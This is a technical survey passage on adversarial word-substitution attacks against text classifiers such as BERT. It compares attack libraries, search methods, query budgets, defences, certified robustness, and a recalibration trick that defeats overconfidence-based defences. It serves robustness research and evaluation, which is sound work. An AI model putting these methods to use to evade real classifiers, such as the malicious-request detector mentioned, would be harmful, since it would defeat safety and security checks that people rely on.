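| HotFlip | 47% | 8% | 2.7 | 105.4 | 2.8 |
| UAT | 43% | 15% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
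| Genetic | 36% | 11% | 4.7 | 242.1 | 54.1 |
| FD | 16% | 24% | 3.1 | 10.9 | 34.6 |

TextFooler had the highest success rate. PSO was within eight points and left fewer grammar errors, but took about eighteen times as long. The error counts are only useful for comparing attacks, because the paper gives no count for the unaltered sentences. SST-2 sentences are in lower case with spaces before the punctuation, so a grammar checker would probably flag errors in them even before an attack.

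The 68% for BAE is hard to believe. It would mean more than 13 changed words in a 20-word sentence, but BAE's average edit distance in the same benchmark is 5.4. Five or six edits can't change 13 words, whether they are to letters or whole words. The benchmark may compare words position by position, so that a replacement that splits or joins a word makes every later word count as changed.

The rows for HotFlip and UAT also need careful reading. Zeng and colleagues classify HotFlip as a gradient attack, but the library's documentation lists only the predicted class and the probabilities as what it needs from the model. Its 105 queries per text also look more typical of a score-based attack. UAT needs only two queries because it learns its trigger words beforehand. Its default triggers are "the", "the" and "the", so a user who skips the learning step will test little more than how the model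 handles extra articles.

Among the other six attacks, SCPN succeeded most often, at 68%, followed by DeepWordBug at 46%, GAN at 41%, VIPER at 27%, TextBugger at 25% and SEA at 12%. But SCPN's altered sentences had an average similarity of only 0.56 to the originals, while every word-level attack scored at least 0.82.

### Five attacks in both libraries

Morris and colleagues had run five of the same attacks on BERT and SST-2 in 2020. They mention no query limit.

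| Attack | Success in TextAttack | Success in OpenAttack | Words changed in TextAttack | Words changed in OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% | 16.9% | 11% |
| PSO | 91.3% | 82% | 12.9% | 14% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% | 18.9% | not given |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% | 14.5% | 68% |
| Genetic | 46.5% | 36% | 20.7% | 11% |

The gaps in the table are unlikely to come from chance in which texts were sampled. With about 1,000 texts per run, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 2.5 points for TextFooler or 4.5 points for the others, and every gap in the table is larger than that.

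The query limit is a more likely explanation for some of the gaps. A limit can only lower a success rate, so it could explain why TextFooler, PSO and the genetic attack did worse in OpenAttack. The explanation fits PSO best. PSO's inventors reported a 91.2% success rate against BERT on SST-2, almost exactly TextAttack's figure. Four of them also worked on OpenAttack, which makes a faulty reimplementation less likely than a search that ran out of queries. A limit can also greatly reduce PSO's success rate. When TextAttack's developers tested PSO on news stories in August 2026, it succeeded 95% of the time without a limit and 23% of the time with a limit of 2,000 queries.

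The toolkits also differ in ways other than the limit. OpenAttack's default population is 20 texts for both PSO and the genetic attack, while TextAttack's is 60. TextAttack's PSO also has more replacement words to choose from, because its developers merged three synonym lists that the inventors had used separately. TextAttack's genetic result comes from the faster version of that attack.

For DeepWordBug, OpenAttack's source code shows a large difference in the attack itself. OpenAttack ranks the words by replacing each in turn with an unknown-word symbol and querying the model. It then replaces one random letter in each of the five most important words with a lookalike character, tests the finished text once, and stops even if the label hasn't changed. This takes one query per word plus one or two more, which fits the benchmark's average of 22 queries, so the 500-query limit made no difference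 for this attack.

TextAttack's recipe ranks the words in the same way but then tries four kinds of edit: swapping neighbouring letters, and substituting, deleting or inserting a letter. It checks the model's prediction as it goes and continues until the label flips, no words are left or the edit distance reaches 30. The two recipes share a name but are different attacks, and TextAttack's has a much better chance of success because it uses more kinds of edit and makes many more attempts.

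With BAE, OpenAttack has the higher success rate instead, so the query limit can't be the cause of the gap. OpenAttack's developers adapted their BAE from the BERT-Attack code. Its documented settings include a sentence encoder but no similarity threshold, while TextAttack's recipe has a threshold of 0.936. Looser rules in OpenAttack would explain its higher success rate, as would the faults in TextAttack's BERT-based transformation, which TextAttack's developers fixed only after publishing the 66.6% figure.

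TextFooler has the smallest gap, and its settings seem to match. OpenAttack's similarity threshold of 0.5 is probably TextAttack's 0.841 expressed in the original code's uncorrected formula. The most likely causes of the gap are therefore the query limit and the victim model. The two teams used separately trained BERT models, and Morris and colleagues don't report their model's accuracy or which part of SST-2 their texts came from. A different random seed alone may not matter much, since the three BERT models in Si and colleagues' seed experiment ended within three points of one another under direct attack. A different number of training rounds or learning rate could have a larger effect.

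The two tables don't show how much each cause contributes, because the model, texts, query limit and settings all differ between them. A direct test would load one saved model into both libraries, attack the same texts with the same query limit, and then match the remaining settings one at a time. Both libraries accept outside models, and at six seconds per text, a TextFooler run on 1,000 sentences takes less than two hours. Until someone runs this test, a success rate from one library is a poor baseline for an attack or defence tested in the other.

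The gaps also weaken the OpenAttack paper's claim that comparing its results with the originally reported ones confirmed that its code was correct. For PSO, the original figure was nine points higher than OpenAttack's.

BERT-Attack isn't among the five attacks that Morris and colleagues reran, but its defaults also differ between toolkits. The default number of candidates for each word is 36 in OpenAttack, and was 48 in TextAttack before it was cut to eight.

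### Reruns against published figures

Morris and colleagues also compared TextAttack's success rates with the rates each attack's inventors had published. The table shows every case where both figures exist, with the published rate first and the rerun second. Each rerun used 1,000 texts, except on IMDB, where it used 100.

| Attack | Model | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
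| TextFooler | LSTM | 96.2 → 97.4 | | 99.7 → 100 | 95.8 → 95.3 | |
| TextFooler | BERT | 86.7 → 88.7 | | 85.0 → 100 | 86.7 → 79.5 | 95.5 → 96.3 |
| PSO | LSTM | | 93.8 → 96.5 | 100 → 100 | | |
| PSO | BERT | | 91.2 → 91.3 | 98.7 → 100 | | 78.9 → 91.8 |
| BAE | LSTM | 70.2 → 74.4 | | 73.2 → 88.8 | | |
| BAE | BERT | 48.3 → 61.5 | | 45.9 → 55.6 | | |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM | | | | 72.5 → 83.4 | |
| Genetic | LSTM | | | 97.0 → 73.0 | | |

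Half of the 18 reruns came within 3 points of the published rate, and the rest differed by 4 to 24 points. Fourteen gave a higher rate than the original, so TextAttack's versions of the attacks tend to be somewhat stronger, or its models somewhat weaker.

Morris and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatches. The genetic result comes from the faster version, whose language checks are stricter, so they expected a lower success rate. As expected, the rate fell by 24 points, and the share of words changed dropped from 14.7% to 4.0%.

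Their explanation for BAE's higher success rates in TextAttack is less convincing. BAE's inventors trained their LSTMs on counter-fitted word vectors, so replacing a word with a synonym hardly changes the model's input. TextAttack's LSTMs use ordinary vectors and should be easier to fool with synonyms. But BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, which often aren't synonyms. Its success rate also rose by 13 and 10 points against BERT, which uses neither kind of vector. The similarity threshold in TextAttack's recipe seems to be looser than the one in BAE's original code, which would explain all four increases.

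The paper says that the merged synonym lists make the PSO attack "slightly more successful", which describes three of the five results. Of the other two, the LSTM result on IMDB stayed at 100%, and the success rate on SNLI rose by almost 13 points.

None of these reasons explains why TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB rose from 85% to 100%. The sample was small, but if the true rate were 85%, the chance of 90 successes in a row would be less than one in a million. On AG News, TextFooler's rate against BERT fell by seven points. A change in the attack's rules would be more likely to move both rates in the same direction, so I would look first at the victim models, which the two teams trained separately.

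A recipe can also leave out part of the original method. According to TextAttack's documentation, its PWWS recipe omits the paper's step for swapping named entities, such as people and places, because that step needs the whole labelled dataset in advance.

### CheckList, TextFlint and Robustness Gym

Attack libraries search for the text edit that most worsens one model's predictions. Three toolkits from 2020 and 2021 help researchers find which kinds of text a model handles badly.

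CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is based on software testing. A user writes many short test cases for one ability, such as understanding negation, and measures how often the model fails. Some cases have a known answer, such as "The food was not good", which should be classified as negative. Others check that an irrelevant change, such as a different city name, doesn't change the prediction. A third type checks the direction of a change, for example that adding "I hated it" doesn't make the prediction for a review more positive. Unlike a success rate for TextFooler, a high failure rate on negation gives a developer something specific to fix.

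Running TextAttack's `checklist` recipe is not the same as testing a model with CheckList, because the recipe covers only changes that should not affect the correct label. It expands or forms contractions, changes names, numbers and places, and searches for a combination that changes the model's prediction.

TextFlint extends the idea to a dozen language tasks, including some that attack libraries mostly don't cover, such as grammatical parsing. It has both task-specific edits and general ones such as typos. Robustness Gym combines four kinds of test: fixed test sets, rule-based edits, adversarial attacks and *subpopulations*, which are parts of a dataset that share some feature, such as very short reviews. A model with 90% accuracy overall may do much worse on one of these subpopulations, even on unaltered text.

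### Which libraries still work in 2026

TextAttack is the safer choice for new work because its developers released a new version in August 2026. OpenAttack's last release was in September 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack* (2025). As of March 2025, OpenAttack's code had not changed since July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms.

OpenAttack probably needs an older version of Python. In January 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thunlp/OpenAttack issues and pull requests* still listed an open report of an error involving `find_loader`, a function that Python 3.12 removed. Another open report was a request for backups of invalid downloads, which suggests that some of the files the library fetches had disappeared.

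These attacks are also available outside the two libraries. With Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026), users of a commercial testing platform can run PWWS, BAE and TextBugger on classifiers that they reach through an API. Unless the platform calls one of the existing libraries, its BAE is a third version, and its results may not match those of either library.

### What a paper must name

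For anyone else to repeat a run, a paper has to name at least four things:

- **The library.** As DeepWordBug shows, the name of an attack isn't enough.
- **The version.** Bug fixes and new defaults have changed several of TextAttack's recipes.
- **The recipe**, with every setting that differs from the default, including the query limit.
- **The model checkpoint**, meaning the exact saved file of trained weights. "BERT fine-tuned on SST-2" describes thousands of different models.

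Results also depend on which texts are attacked. The example code on the package page for OpenAttack, by Zeng and colleagues, attacks the first 20 sentences of the *training* set, which the model was probably trained on. It also splits the original sentiment ratings at 0.5, which keeps the near-neutral sentences that SST-2 leaves out. A result from this code would therefore be mislabeled if it were reported as a result on SST-2.

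The notes to TextAttack's August 2026 PSO test are a good example to follow. They list the classifier (`cnn-ag-news`), the dataset, the number of texts and their starting position, the random seed, the query limit and the script for repeating the comparison. A paper should also include the library version and a permanent copy of the checkpoint, because readers can't get the model from its name once the download link stops working.

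## How much do an attack's settings change the score?

Changing the rules about which edits are allowed can move an attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Changing the search method usually moves it by much less, though it can multiply the number of queries by a hundred or more. To separate the two effects, *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) ran ten search methods on the same search spaces.

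Inventors of new attacks often changed the search method and the search space at once. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared TextFooler with the genetic attack, but TextFooler filtered its altered texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. Another team claimed in 2019 that its sampling method beat the genetic attack, but the team had left out the constraints that keep an altered text close to the original. A looser search space contains more edits that fool the model, so a poor search method can win just because its space is easier to search.

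### The size of the space and the cost of searching it

Suppose that a text has $W$ words and that each has $T$ possible replacements. Every word then has $T+1$ options, counting the original, so the number of altered texts is

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

A 20-word sentence with 8 possible replacements per word has 9²⁰ − 1, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, altered versions. Classifying them all at a million per second would take roughly 385,000 years. Constraints reduce the number of allowed versions, but an attack can still usually test only a tiny fraction of them.

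The search methods differ in how they choose that part. Plain greedy search tests every replacement for every word, makes the best swap and repeats. Ranked greedy search, which TextFooler and BAE use, first ranks the words and then goes through them once in that order. Beam search works like plain greedy search but keeps the best $b$ texts after each round instead of one. The genetic attack and PSO maintain a population of $p$ texts for up to $g$ rounds.

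| Search method | Queries grow with | 20 words, 8 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | $W \cdot T$ | 160 |
| Plain greedy | $W^2 \cdot T$ | 3,200 |
| Genetic, 60 texts, 20 rounds | $g \cdot p \cdot T$ | 9,600 |
| Beam, width 8 | $b \cdot W^2 \cdot T$ | 25,600 |
| PSO, 60 texts, 20 rounds | $g \cdot p \cdot W \cdot T$ | 192,000 |

The last column shows only the scale of the worst-case number of queries. The formulas leave out constant factors and smaller terms, such as the queries for ranking the words, and an attack can use fewer queries because it stops as soon as the label flips. They are mainly useful for showing how the number of queries grows with text length. Doubling the length doubles the worst-case number for ranked greedy search but quadruples it for plain greedy and beam search.

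### Ten search methods in three spaces

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset except MR, from which they took 500. Each search method ran in three spaces:

- The *embedding* space takes replacements from the counter-fitted embedding that TextFooler uses. The two words need a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the two texts need a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore compares texts by matching up their words' BERT vectors.
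- The *HowNet* space takes words with the same sememes, as PSO's inventors did, and has the same BERTScore threshold.
- The *WordNet* space takes synonyms from WordNet and requires a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

In all three, a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word. The table shows the attack success rates against BERT on MR, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

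| Search method | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy, ranked as in PWWS | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) |
| Plain greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
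| PSO | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

In the embedding space, every method succeeds on 17% to 22% of the texts. The best and worst methods differ by 24 texts out of 500, and swapping words in random order does as well as ranking them by deletion. But switching plain greedy search from the embedding space to HowNet raises its success rate from 20.6% to 78.6%.

The search method matters much more in HowNet, where success ranges from 48.8% to 82.4%, than in the embedding space. This is probably because the embedding space's 0.9 threshold leaves few replacements for each word, so even a crude search tries most of the edits worth trying. Plain greedy search averaged 35 queries per success in the embedding space and 214 in HowNet, which fits this explanation. A test in a strict space can therefore make two search methods look equal even if one is much better in a larger space.

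Stricter constraints can have an even larger effect. TextFooler combines greedy search, ranked by deletion, with replacements from the counter-fitted embedding. When Morris and colleagues reran it with its default settings, including a minimum word similarity of 0.5, it fooled BERT on 88.7% of MR texts. The same combination fooled BERT on only 17.0% of them in Yoo and colleagues' embedding space. Both runs used the same search method, so it explains none of the gap. The difference in word-similarity thresholds may not explain all of it, because the two runs also checked whole texts differently.

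### The price of the last few points

On long texts, a slightly higher success rate can require far more queries. Against BERT on Yelp with HowNet replacements, a ranked greedy search succeeded on 92.3% of reviews and averaged 344 queries. PSO succeeded on 96.6% but averaged 62,346 queries, 181 times as many. If the model answers 100 queries per second, the greedy search takes about three seconds per review and PSO takes more than ten minutes.

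The difference in total queries could be larger or smaller than these averages show, because they cover only successful attacks. A failed attack has usually tried every option its search allows, which can take far more queries than a success.

Across all the tests, PSO's success rate was on average only 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with a width of eight, but PSO used 6.3 times as many queries, excluding one outlier. The genetic attack did worse, needing more queries than this beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and space, and achieving a higher success rate in only one. Researchers still develop genetic attacks, including the one Singh and colleagues published in 2026.

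PWWS's word ranking is a reasonable compromise for long texts. On Yelp, PWWS always used less than half as many queries as plain greedy search, and against BERT with HowNet replacements it also succeeded slightly more often (95.1% compared with 93.2%). Yoo and colleagues also questioned the ranking's value because PWWS used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations and had a success rate 2.5 points lower on average, but all eight of those combinations used the short texts of MR and SNLI.

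Extra queries can also lead to smaller edits. In the embedding space, on the Yelp reviews that every method flipped, beam search with a width of eight changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for greedy search ranked by deletion. An attack with a slightly higher success rate and much smaller edits may be worth the extra queries if people will read the altered texts.

### Query budgets

The query budget can change which attack looks strongest. Yoo and colleagues calculated success rates for budgets of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, ranked greedy searches did best with small budgets because they start making useful swaps early. Plain greedy and beam search overtook them with larger budgets. The genetic attack and PSO lagged behind.

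SNLI was an exception because its sentences are short. Ranking the words takes one query per word, which may be more than the rest of the attack needs. In the embedding space, plain greedy search averaged 7 queries per success against BERT, while greedy search with words ranked by deletion averaged 22 and succeeded slightly less often.

A budget therefore tests an attack's speed as well as its strength. That is appropriate for estimating what an attacker could do through a paid or closely monitored service, but less so for judging a model's robustness, which a low budget can exaggerate.

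Researchers are still working on ways to rank words with fewer queries. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) first remove whole sentences to find the most important one, then look for the most important words inside it. Against a DistilBERT model on IMDB, this cut the average number of queries per successful attack from 425 to 362 (15%), while the success rate fell only from 99% to 98%.

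### TextDefender's four limits

Settings matter just as much when researchers compare defences. If one team tests its defence against an attack that can change at most 10% of the words and another team sets no limit, their scores are not comparable. Li and colleagues built the TextDefender benchmark to test eleven defences under the same four limits.

| Limit | Value | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
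| Similarity to the original text | at least 0.84 | taken from TextFooler's settings in TextAttack |
| Replacements per word, $K$ | at most 50 | the point where more replacements hardly lowered accuracy |
| Share of words changed | at most 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB | the same method |
| Queries per text | at most $50 \times L$, for a text of $L$ words | the number of swaps a greedy search could try |

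To set the number of replacements, $K$, Li and colleagues ran five attacks on an undefended BERT model with different values of $K$ and kept the other settings fixed. On AG News, accuracy under attack fell more and more slowly as $K$ rose, and hardly changed beyond $K = 50$. They then varied the share of changed words in the same way. IMDB has a lower percentage limit than AG News, but its reviews are much longer, so an attack can change about 20 words in a typical review and 13 in a typical news story.

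This procedure finds limits that leave the attacks nearly at full strength. It doesn't test whether the altered texts still mean the same thing, and a word's fiftieth-nearest neighbour is often not a synonym. Li and colleagues limited the share of changed words partly because, they argued, defences could hardly resist attacks that sometimes replaced every word in a sentence.

Li and colleagues describe the similarity limit as a cosine similarity, but TextAttack's threshold of 0.84 for TextFooler is an angular similarity. Anyone who repeats the benchmark should check which measure the code uses.

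The query budget allows about 2,200 queries for an average news story and 10,400 for an average film review. TextFooler needed far fewer against the undefended model, averaging 317 for news stories and 488 for film reviews. The budget mattered more for the genetic attack and PSO, which did poorly under it in early tests and were very slow. Li and colleagues left both out, so their benchmark measures defence against greedy attacks only.

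### How the defences compared

The table shows accuracy under attack on AG News for an undefended BERT model and six of the defences. TextBugger changes both characters and words.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| PGD-K | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
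| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

Data augmentation adds texts altered by an attack to the training data. During training, PGD-K and FreeLB shift the numbers that represent each word, rather than searching for real words. They shift the numbers in whatever direction increases the model's error, then train the model to classify the shifted text correctly. Li and colleagues' FreeLB++ removes FreeLB's limit on how far the numbers can move. SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of a text, which SAFER makes by swapping in synonyms and RanMASK by hiding words.

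How much a defence helps depends on the attack. PGD-K adds 5.7 points under TextFooler and 12.2 under BERT-Attack, so it would look about twice as effective in a paper that used only BERT-Attack as in one that used only TextFooler. The attack also affects how defences rank. FreeLB++ is the best of the eleven under TextFooler but seventh under BERT-Attack, behind ordinary FreeLB.

The dataset also matters. On IMDB, PGD-K's gains under the same two attacks were almost equal, at 15.7 and 15.2 points, and FreeLB++ did best under all three attacks. Data augmentation raised accuracy under BERT-Attack by 15.7 points on AG News but by only 1.6 on IMDB, from 5.8% to 7.4%.

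Defences also have settings, which can matter more than the choice of defence. In a separate test on AG News, Li and colleagues raised the limit on how far PGD-K can move word representations from 0.01 to 0.1. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 43.6%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly. The 24.8% in the main table is therefore far below what PGD-K can achieve. Part of FreeLB++'s lead comes from tuning it carefully while leaving the other methods at their usual settings.

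Some defences also depend on having the attacker's word list. SAFER trains on synonyms from a fixed list, and earlier tests often used the attacker's list for this. Li and colleagues used a list built from a different embedding instead. Under TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 46.6% with the attacker's list and 31.8% without it. The same change lowered the accuracy of two similar defences, DNE and ASCC, by 16 and 11 points. Real attackers don't share their word lists, so the lower scores are more realistic.

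### Certified robustness

A *certified* defence can prove that a model is safe against a fixed set of edits, which an attack can't do. *SAFER* (2020) defines a model as certified robust on a text if it classifies the text correctly under every combination of replacements from a predefined synonym table.

Testing each combination is impossible. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that the median IMDB review had 10³¹ allowed versions. They instead used *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the range of values that each number inside the network could take. If $S_i$ is the set of words allowed at position $i$, including the original, and $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the vector for word $w$, then the range at the input is

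$$\left[\min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j,\ \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j\right]$$

The method then calculates the range at each later layer from the ranges before it. For example, a toy classifier might compute $2a - b$ and label a text positive if the result is above zero. If the allowed words keep $a$ between 0.3 and 0.9 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is above zero, so no allowed replacement can flip the label.

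The calculation can overstate the worst case because the lowest $a$ and the highest $b$ may belong to different words, in which case no real text combines both. For ordinary models, the ranges become so wide that they prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues could certify their normally trained CNN's answers on only 0.1% of IMDB reviews, although it kept 7.9% accuracy under the genetic attack. They therefore trained new models to keep the worst-case error small.

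The best of these, another CNN, had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy under the genetic attack of 75.0%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, because the certificate gives a lower limit and the attack gives an upper one. It is rarely known so precisely. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. This robustness came with a drop in clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

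The guarantee covers only substitutions from the word list. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight neighbours for each word, and a language model ruled out some of those. TextFooler considers up to 50, and the certificate doesn't cover the extra ones, nor does it cover inserted words, deleted words or typos. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, certified models against character changes as well as synonyms, but they too had to define the allowed changes in advance.

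Newer methods limit how sharply the model's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate the largest possible effect of each input number on each output. If $M_{ij}$ is the steepest rate at which output $i$ can change with input $j$, and an edit changes input $j$ by $\delta_j$, then the output can change by at most

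$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

They train the model to keep the values of $M$ small. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) also limit how quickly those rates can change, which adds a second term to the bound. This term is positive, so with the same $M$ it can only make the bound looser. Any improvement must therefore come from the smoother models that the extra training produces.

The word "certified" also needs checking in these papers. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points more than interval bound propagation. But in their results table, both the 84.3% and the 67.6% for interval bound propagation are accuracies under the PSO attack. Those are upper limits on robust accuracy, whereas Jia and colleagues' 74.2% is a proven lower limit.

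The 2026 paper reports 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, about 23.4 points above the earlier method. That implies a score of 67.3% for the earlier method, which is exactly its accuracy under PSO with a CNN, so the 90.7% is probably an attack result too.

### Attacks that account for the defence

A defence can make an attack fail without making the model any more robust. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this by changing only how confident a model appeared. A classifier first computes a raw score $l_c$ for each category $c$, then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number $\tau$, called the *temperature*, changes the probabilities but never the winning category:

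$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{l_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{l_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose a classifier has two categories and the correct one scores 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1, its probability is 95%. If deleting a word cuts the gap to 1 point, the probability falls to 73%, which shows that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.01, the gaps become 300 and 100 points and both probabilities round to 100%, so the attack can no longer identify the important words.

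Raina and colleagues made a DeBERTa model (a later relative of BERT) overconfident in this way and attacked it on MR. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, even though the change did not alter the label it gave to any text. Under BAE, accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%, so the apparent gain again depended on the attack.

An attacker can undo the trick by using some labelled texts to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match how often it is right. The attacker then runs the attack on a copy of the model recalibrated to that temperature and submits the altered texts to the original. With this step, accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.8%. Recalibration needs the raw scores, so a service that returns only the winning label would block it, though attacks designed for that setting would still work.

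Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT, a training method that others had developed for image classifiers. The model's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%, but it fell to 18.4% after recalibration, almost the same as for the undefended model. One step in the training had made the model nearly 100% confident in every prediction. SAFER's large gain from majority voting may be partly an illusion of the same kind.

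Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model in every robustness test. They also found that training at a high temperature gives some real protection, because it makes the model separate the categories more widely. On MR, this training raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% even after recalibration.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) tested the same idea in a successor to TextDefender and found a much larger effect. Their DeBERTa model's accuracy on MR rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points instead of 8. They used a lower training temperature and trained their own models, which could explain some of the difference. But they ran TextFooler with its default settings and describe no recalibration step, so much of the gain may come from disrupting the attack's search. Rerunning the attacks on recalibrated copies of the models would show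 how much.

### Settings in recent papers

Most of the recent papers on defences run ready-made attacks without adapting them to the defence. Wang and Lin used TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's defaults, which set no limit on the share of words changed. Unlike most researchers, they attacked whole test sets instead of samples. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses the same two attacks and PWWS, also from TextAttack. Both papers acknowledge that the attacks are old. According to Wang and Lin, neither TextAttack nor OpenAttack had any attacks developed after 2020 as of early 2025.

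Which of two standard attacks is stronger can depend on the dataset. On SST-2, TextFooler cut the accuracy of Wang and Lin's undefended BERT model to 6.6%, while TextBugger cut it to 28.1%. On SciTail, where the model judges whether one science statement follows from another, TextBugger was stronger, cutting accuracy to 32.2% compared with 44.5% for TextFooler.

For their CNN and LSTM models, Bouri and Saoud followed the convention from work on certified defences, which allows eight neighbours per word as replacements, each within a distance of 0.5 in the embedding. They attacked 1,000 sampled texts per dataset. Allowing eight neighbours makes the test much easier than allowing 50, as TextDefender does. Before any constraints, a 20-word text has about 10¹⁵ times as many altered versions with 50 replacements per word as with eight.

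Bouri and Saoud's BERT results combine different settings in one table. The model with their defence scores 90.6% under TextFooler on IMDB, while FreeLB++ scores 45.3% and the undefended model 10.3%. Most of the figures for other defences match those in Li and colleagues' paper, apart from rounding. Li and colleagues used 1,000 texts and TextDefender's limits, but Bouri and Saoud attacked 500 texts with TextFooler's default settings. SAFER scores 9.5% in Bouri and Saoud's table and 39.5% in Li and colleagues'. The 45-point gain over FreeLB++ is too large to dismiss because of these differences, but measuring it properly would require attacking both models under the same settings.

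The choice of attacks can be just as important outside the usual datasets. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a classifier that detects malicious web requests and tests it with five attacks. Accuracy ranged from 63.2% to 83.9%, depending on the attack and dataset. The classifier was least robust to a version of A2T, which uses the model's gradients. TextFooler had the lowest success rate, so testing with it alone would have made the classifier look considerably safer.

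## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

TextFooler once changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, but most people would now call the review negative too. If an edit changes the true label, the model's new prediction is correct and the attack hasn't found a weakness.

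Such failures appear even among ten MR attacks that Morris and colleagues picked at random. One changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and another changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals".

Image attacks usually preserve what an image shows because a viewer can't see the added noise. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that this isn't true of text. Changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves a sentence looking almost the same but can reverse its sentiment. Without a check on the label, an attack could trivially fool a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful". They asked crowd workers to label texts from three attacks on an LSTM and found that the attacks partly "cheat" by changing the correct label.

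An altered text is *valid* if human readers still give it its original label, and *natural* if they take it for ordinary human writing. A text can pass either test and fail the other.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sorted the rules an altered text might have to follow into four kinds and illustrated each with an edit of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

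| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammar errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with more misspellings elsewhere |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

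The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while someone who attacks by misspelling words accepts incorrect spelling. Synonym attacks are supposed to satisfy all four constraints, and Morris and colleagues tested whether two such attacks did.

Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier for each combination of attack and dataset, and paid ten crowd workers to compare each with its original. The workers rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

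Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, but people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Even with the clearer question, only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer on a typical pair.

LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Zeng and colleagues also used, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, the number of cases of "a" or "an" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick".

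In a separate test on TextFooler's MR sentences, workers saw real and altered sentences in mixed order and judged which were altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They identified 57% of the altered sentences and mistook 19% of the real ones for altered.

### TFAdjusted

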